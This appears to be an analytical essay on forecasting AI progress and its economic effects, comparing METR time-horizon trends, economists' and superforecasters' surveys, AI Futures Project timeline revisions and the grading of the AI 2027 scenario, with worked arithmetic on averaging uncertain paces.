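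Unlike the AI Futures Model, this model has no feedback from AI research to AI's abilities, so the modeler has to include any such acceleration in the assumed inputs. Several outside economists reviewed a draft, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists objections that remain open. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

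Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. On the assumed curves, the share of labor tasks done with AI rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 1.9%, 2.8% or 4.5% a year later. The extreme path might stand out by then, but the other two would be hard to tell apart because the 10% starting value for adoption is a rough judgment.

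### Where reliability went

The model has no reliability threshold. The closest thing to one is in the ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, from which Korinek and colleagues took their 2030 shares of 20% (the low end), 30% (the middle) and 50% (near the high end). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes the raters' rule, which counts a task as directly exposed if a language model can cut the time it takes by at least half. A second category covers tasks that would need extra software built on the language model to save that much time.

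One can translate the rule into a success rate, p, with the earlier formula for checked work, where T is the time a person needs for the task and c is the time she needs to check the AI's attempt. Using AI at least halves her time when:

p ≥ 0.5 + c / T

If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, the AI has to succeed at least 70% of the time. But a tool that drafts half a report and leaves the rest to the worker could also meet the rule, so a task may count as exposed even if AI never completes it alone.

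This fits badly with the extreme scenario, in which AI does 90% of its tasks without a worker. With nobody to redo the failures, the success rate has to be much higher than 70%. Going from 70% to 99% would take about two years at METR's pace and about nine at the pace in the MIT survey. A forecaster who reads the 50% as work that AI can do unsupervised should therefore expect AI to reach it well after it can halve the time such work takes.

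Halving the time a task takes doubles productivity on it, but the modest and substantial scenarios assume gains of 35% and 57% on the affected tasks. Korinek and colleagues base their gains on field trials and leading firms. If those gains account for time lost to errors and checking, poor reliability lowers the gain per task in the model but doesn't change the share of tasks.

The ratings are also outdated. They describe what GPT-4 could do with suitable software around it, so even the extreme scenario puts no more work within AI's reach in 2030 than the more generous ratings already did for GPT-4. But GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes, so the raters were most likely counting tasks it could speed up, including many it couldn't complete.

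### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 U.S. adults in August 2026 when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged in difficulty from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Of the respondents, 24% thought that AI could already build and maintain a working software product. More than half (52%) expected that by 2030 it would be able to run a small online business at a profit with no employees, and 39% expected that it would be able to make the Nobel-level discovery by then. Another 40% said that AI would never make such a discovery.

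To turn these answers into a share of work, Korinek and colleagues gave each of the eight tasks an equal weight of about 12% of cognitive work. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of them by 2030, which implies AI could do 44% of all labor tasks, a share between the substantial and extreme scenarios. The middle half of estimates ranged from 20% to 59%. Adding respondents' answers about adoption, automation, time savings and job searches gave a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario.

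Weighting the eight tasks equally is hard to defend, because routine emails take up far more of the working day than Nobel-level research. Workers in cognitive occupations also estimated what share of their own hours goes to tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. Their median answer was 27%, far below the 71% that Korinek and colleagues calculated from the equally weighted tasks.

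If 27% applied to all cognitive work, only 17% of labor tasks would be within AI's reach, less than in the modest scenario. With the other median answers unchanged, the productivity gain would fall from about 4.6% to 1.8%. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI will be able to do, as they often do in surveys about new technology. But they also know their working day in more detail than a list of eight tasks can describe.

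### One formula with two sets of inputs

Two papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years by multiplying the same four quantities, but their forecasts were far apart. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
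| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost savings | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of value added in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the results differ by a factor of ten because the differences multiply. The exposed share matters most. If Acemoglu had used 60% for it and kept his other numbers, his estimated gain would have been 2%.

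Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work that AI takes on: 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. These shares are close to the 4% and 30% in the modest and extreme scenarios, though the definitions differ somewhat. Aghion and Bunel's productivity gain is only about half the extreme scenario's 13.4%, mainly because they assume smaller savings on each task. They also allow ten years to reach 30%, whereas Korinek and colleagues reach it by 2030.

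Reliability can enter this formula through the second row. According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu thinks most exposed tasks are low in value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. If AI became dependable enough to raise the profitable share from 23% to 50%, his estimate would rise from 0.66% to 1.4%. But the formula does not include a success rate, so it cannot be used to calculate how reliable AI would have to become for that to happen.

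### Earlier models based on computing power

Two earlier models, which Korinek and colleagues cite as comparisons for their extreme scenario, derive the share of work from growth in computing power. Tom Davidson's 2023 model centers on how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20% of them. If it took 1,000 times as much and effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI would go from 20% to all of these tasks in three years, or sooner if AI sped up its own development.

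Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, the amount of computation they require. As computing power grows, AI can do more complex tasks, and the share of tasks it can do at any date depends on how many there are at each level of complexity. If complexity has an upper limit, AI can eventually do all work, but if there is a long tail of ever more complex tasks, some work may always remain for people.

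This idea also gives one interpretation of the logistic path. Suppose computing power grows at a constant rate and the logarithm of task complexity follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve. The share of tasks AI can do then follows a logistic curve, and κ is the growth rate of computing power divided by the spread in complexity. A κ of 0.33 could mean fast growth and tasks that vary widely in complexity, or slow growth and tasks of similar complexity. A forecaster who sets the share directly doesn't have to choose between these explanations, but can't tell how a slowdown in computing power would shift the forecast date.

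### Economists' forecasts for three speeds of progress

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the economy under three descriptions of AI in 2030. The project involved the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, and ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

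In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and it outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents.

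Under these descriptions, unlike the exposure ratings, an ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and as reliably as humans do today. The survey gives no figure for human reliability, so the forecast depends on what figure is assumed. Suppose humans are 90% reliable and the moderate scenario's software jobs require a 40-hour horizon at that reliability. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the combined formula gives January 2028 at a doubling time of 131 days and January 2029 at 196.5 days. If humans are 99% reliable, the dates are mid-2029 and early 2031, and the second is past the survey's deadline of the end of 2030. Freelance jobs are probably also harder for AI than METR's tasks, which would delay all four dates.

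On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, giving the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. Even so, the median economist expected GDP to grow by only 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, close to the recent rate. In their written explanations, economists most often pointed out that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to raise productivity.

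For employment, the survey focused on labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The economists' median forecasts were:

| Year | Slow progress | Overall forecast | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 61.5% | 61.0% | about 59% |
| 2050 | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Much of the decline reflects an aging population. By comparing the slow and rapid forecasts for 2050, Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid case. In that case, economists expected office and professional jobs to stay at 20% to 21% of the labor force and skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink to 8% by 2050. In Korinek and colleagues' model, by contrast, cognitive employment falls and all other employment grows. The forecast differs from the model partly because the rapid scenario includes capable robots.

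The two sets of results differ even more on growth. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected GDP to grow by 3.3% a year from 2025 to 2029. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth averages almost 8% a year over the same period, even though the AI in that scenario can't do physical work. The economists surveyed evidently expect much slower adoption, much smaller gains from it, or both.

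Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited to take part in Karger and colleagues' survey completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the answers to correct for this changed the results little. It is also puzzling that economists were no more likely to expect job losses in occupations rated as highly exposed to AI. Either they put little trust in such ratings or they think exposure is a poor predictor of whether an occupation will shrink.

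Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came more from differing views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from differing views of how soon it would arrive. In the participation forecasts for 2030, moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would lower expected participation by only about 0.2 points, while the economists' combined 80% range within the rapid scenario alone runs from 53% to 64%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives a typical economist's 80% range for 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%. A better estimate of the pace would therefore narrow forecasts of AI's abilities much more than forecasts of how many people will have jobs.

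## Why one trend line and a range of paces give different forecasts

Extending a single trend line gives a conditional forecast, a date that holds only if the pace stays the same. An unconditional forecast has to allow for a change of pace, so it needs several possible paces and a probability for each, much like the three speeds of progress that Karger and colleagues presented to economists.

Going from 8-hour tasks to 2,048-hour tasks, about a work year, takes eight doublings. At METR's three doubling times of 89, 131 and 196.5 days, that would take 712, 1,048 or 1,572 days. A forecaster who trusts only the middle pace would predict 1,048 days. If she considers all three equally likely, she would put the chance of reaching 2,048-hour tasks at one in three within two years and two in three within three years.

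She may still want a single number, and then it matters what she averages.

| Quantity averaged | Days until the horizon reaches 2,048 hours |
|---|---|
| The three waits | 1,111 |
| The three growth rates | 1,002 |
| The three horizons on each day | 835 |

The growth rates average 0.007986 doublings a day, and eight doublings at that rate take 1,002 days. This is less than the average wait because a slow pace adds more days than an equally likely fast pace saves. Averaging the horizons gives the earliest date because the fastest path makes up most of the average. By day 835, the horizon has grown 667-fold on the fastest path and 19-fold on the slowest. The average horizon has reached a work year by then, although two of the three paths have not.

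The average horizon is a poor basis for forecasting a date. The average wait is the right number if each day of waiting matters equally. The median wait, 1,048 days here, gives the date that AI is as likely to beat as to miss.

### What a small chance of a stall does

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that progress stalls for ten years along the way. That adds 365 days to the average wait, raising it from 1,111 days to 1,476. The median wait across the three paces stays at 1,048 days. With a smooth range of paces, and an 80% chance that the pace is between 89 and 196.5 days per doubling, the median would rise by about a month and a half. If the stall were permanent, the average would be infinite, but the median would be the same as with a ten-year stall.

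The AI Futures Project's forecasts for an automated coder have such a tail. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

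The three forecasters' earliest dates differ by five months, their medians by a little over two years and their latest dates by 40 years. Lifland's median wait was under three and a half years, but his average wait must have been more than six, because he gave a 10% chance to dates at least 44 years away.

Part of such a tail is a deliberate allowance for the unknown. The project's model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. The adjustment is sensible, but no data determine its size.

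### Why the range widens

If the pace is constant but unknown, the gap between the earliest and latest forecast dates grows in proportion to the number of doublings. For METR's three paces, it exceeds two years after eight doublings. The horizons spread faster. The fastest pace gives a horizon 4.7 times as long as the slowest after one year, and about 106 times as long after three.

The range would widen more slowly if the pace varied at random from one doubling to the next, because fast and slow stretches would partly cancel out. Drawing one of the three paces at random for each doubling gives a standard deviation of 125 days after eight doublings, compared with 354 days for drawing one pace and keeping it throughout. A simulation that draws a new pace for each doubling can therefore produce a range only about a third as wide as the forecaster's uncertainty implies.

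Resampling the data behind one trend line also understates the range, because every resampled line assumes that the forecaster chose the right period and the right measure. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 gives a standard deviation of about 110 days in the time eight doublings take. Including the differences between the three trend lines, weighted equally, raises it to about 370 days. The equal weights are arbitrary, but most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of line as long as all three lines get substantial weight.

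METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows the same problem with a different measure. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and tracked its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the main estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is below the 95% interval.

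A gain that took two years at the old pace would take just under 13 months at 1.9 times that pace, 17 months at 1.4 times and 22 months at 1.1 times. Anthropic's estimate of the pace also depends on which of its models it counts. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the company's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR thought the true figure was about 2 but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, a wider range than its statistical interval.

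### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

People can also decide to change the pace. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for such decisions. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed that they did not. The project now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates in the table above are conditional on that pace, even though they come with full probability ranges.

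Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one takes two more numbers. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if nobody slows down. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown and that it would cut the figure to 20%. The unconditional chance is then:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

The median has moved past January 2030, although what is technically feasible hasn't changed. A slowdown is a real possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for one, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, though not from President Trump or Nvidia's Jensen Huang. A company planning its staffing for 2030 needs the unconditional forecast, but a government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the conditional one, because the unconditional forecast already includes a prediction of what that government will decide.

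Conditional forecasts can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people who ask what will happen *if* something occurs usually want to know what it would *cause*. Suppose someone asks when AI will manage year-long tasks if investment falls. Investment might fall because AI had already disappointed investors, in which case progress would be slow for other reasons too, and the forecast date would be later than the loss of money alone could explain. Whitfill and colleagues avoided this problem by modeling the effect of compute directly, but their result depends on the model being right.

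### Grading *AI 2027*

A conditional forecast written as a detailed scenario can be tested at many points. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) put dates on benchmark scores, company revenue, computing power and much else. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and found that, overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

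That one figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the path the project originally published, which contained an error. AI sped up research less than predicted, but much of that shortfall came from a lower estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, not from slow growth afterwards.

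The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging all 15 directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project instead averaged within categories first, so that the seven predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. That choice is reasonable, though a critic who cared more about hardware could defend the higher figure.

To get a date from a multiplier m, one stretches the scenario's calendar:

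months after April 2025 = months in the scenario / m

The scenario puts full automation of coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence by the end of that year, 33 months after publication. The table shows the formula's results for the February figures and for the 75% and 90% from later gradings.

| Pace relative to the scenario | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
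|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The 58% and 84% figures both come from the same 15 predictions, but choosing one over the other moves the forecast for coding automation by 11 months and the forecast for superintelligence by a year and a half.

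The formula also assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole scenario. But the graded predictions cover 2025, when AI contributed little to research, while the scenario's progress in 2027 comes mostly from AI improving AI. A world that moved at 65% of the scenario's early pace could later fall far behind it or catch up, depending on how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement. The project also expected growth in compute and staff to slow. Before allowing for this, it dated the whole takeoff, from coding automation to superintelligence, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Afterward, the dates were between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

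In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the post that the figure was now more like 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. If progress was at 65% for the first nine months and 75% over the first fifteen, it must have been about 90% in the first half of 2026. But the August grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench score that had lagged so badly, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the change in what the project graded.

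The scenario was set in 2027, which its creators considered the most likely year at publication, but their medians were somewhat later. When a distribution has a long tail on the late side, the most likely year comes before the median, so events should usually run slower than a scenario set in that year. A pace of 65% or 75% therefore doesn't by itself mean the forecast failed. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the project's model gave December 2028, and in August 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, he thought 2030 looked closer to right.

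### Four revisions in a year

The project's timelines got longer over 2025, then shorter in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because METR had measured faster progress. By August, his median was November 2027.

The August forecast mixed three methods, with weights that each forecaster chose. One extended time horizons and another extended company revenue. The method the project preferred extends coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The wait is then:

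5 × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives May 2028. The project estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study, and starting from that level with a 5-month doubling time would give the spring of 2030. The forecast therefore still depends on pace and starting level when the measure is uplift instead of time horizon, although people agree more about the uplift that would count as an automated coder than about the time horizon that would.

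Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the methods shared a model of how AI speeds up research. An error in that model would make all three dates wrong.

In November, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that AI progress was accelerating, and METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

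The forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is an AI that a company would rather have than all of its human researchers, a harder milestone than the automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The new dates come from several extrapolations:

| Basis of the extrapolation | Superhuman AI researcher |
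|---|---|
| Speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates span about 16 months. As in August, they aren't independent, because much of the evidence comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic of rapid acceleration who thinks the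 report is "missing too much".

The last row of the table shows how a forecaster can update a range without choosing a new trend. Lifland and colleagues discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate and took the median of the rest. This is sound if the model is right about what follows a fast start. But the remaining simulations were very unlikely under the original model, so the result depends on the part of the model with the least support. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later, because the simulations that met both conditions had slower growth.

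The evidence from November was mixed. Naam found that at 80% reliability, the length of tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply. AI could be improving quickly on Anthropic's benchmarks and more slowly at OpenAI's daily work. For forecasts of daily work, Naam's comparison deserves more weight than the November update gave it, even though four months is a short period for measuring a pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now treating the earliest dates as the baseline. His view seems a more reasonable reading of a single, heavily redacted report.

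### How experts and superforecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, whose median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 3.4 hours from there takes 0.13 doublings, or 17 days at one doubling every 131 days. The median would be right only if the doubling time lengthened to almost five years.

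The forecast was less strange as a continuation of the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February. If the best horizon doubled every 196.5 days, which is the pace since 2019 and the slowest of METR's three, it would reach 3.4 hours in early December. Mythos Preview achieved nearly all of that growth within three months. Starting from Mythos Preview in May, an 80% horizon of 8 hours is 1.4 doublings away, which would take until early November 2026 at the middle pace and about the start of February 2027 at the slowest.

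Panelists have since revised their forecasts in line with events. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's March 2025 figures for a continuation of the trend were also too slow. A trend line fitted too early can therefore underestimate progress, as experts did.

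Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey whose respondents expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Raising every forecast to correct for underestimation would have improved the revenue forecast but made the benchmark forecast worse.

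### Paths without probabilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses four paths for AI to 2030 set out by the OECD. Progress could stall, slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate. Including all four keeps readers from treating the current trend as the only possibility. Calculating a median or an average would also require a probability for each path.

A rough calculation with METR's numbers shows how far apart four such paths can end up. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the 50% horizon at the start of 2030 would still be 12 hours if progress stalled immediately. It would be about 1,800 hours, nearly a work year, if it doubled every 196.5 days, and about 11 work years if it doubled every 131. If it doubled every 89 days, it would be about 400 work years, though the measure has little meaning at that length. If the four paths were equally likely, there would be a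 50% chance of a horizon under one work year and a 50% chance of one over ten work years, and the midpoint between those two groups would match none of the paths.

### When to use a line and when to use a range

An advantage of a single trend line is that anyone can reproduce it and see when it fails. Malo and colleagues' line for systems from 2023 and 2024 made a definite prediction for each later system, so they could show that it was too slow. A wide range is much harder to prove wrong. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder runs from June 2027 to October 2070, so only an arrival before mid-2027 could count against it in the next few years.

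A forecast based on a range of paces can also hide an arbitrary choice of weights. For the eight doublings at the start of this section, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% on the fast, middle and slow paces give an average wait of 985 days. Reversing the weights alone raises the average to 1,243 days, more than eight months longer.

The weights start out arbitrary, but measurements can update them. Suppose all three paces are equally likely at first, and after a year the horizon has grown 12-fold, with a standard error of one doubling. The fastest pace implied 17-fold growth, the middle one 6.9-fold and the slowest 3.6-fold. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities become 48%, 40% and 12%, which makes the slowest pace much less likely but barely separates the other two. The average wait for the same eight doublings falls from 1,111 days to about 950.

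For a target one or two doublings away, a single trend line is usually enough. For more distant targets, the range of paces matters most to people who have to prepare in advance. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and has to be ready before AI can do year-long tasks. On the middle trend line alone, AI can do those tasks after 1,048 days, which leaves more than ten months to spare. With three equally likely paces, there is a one in three chance that the safeguard will be late, and its builders may decide to start now.
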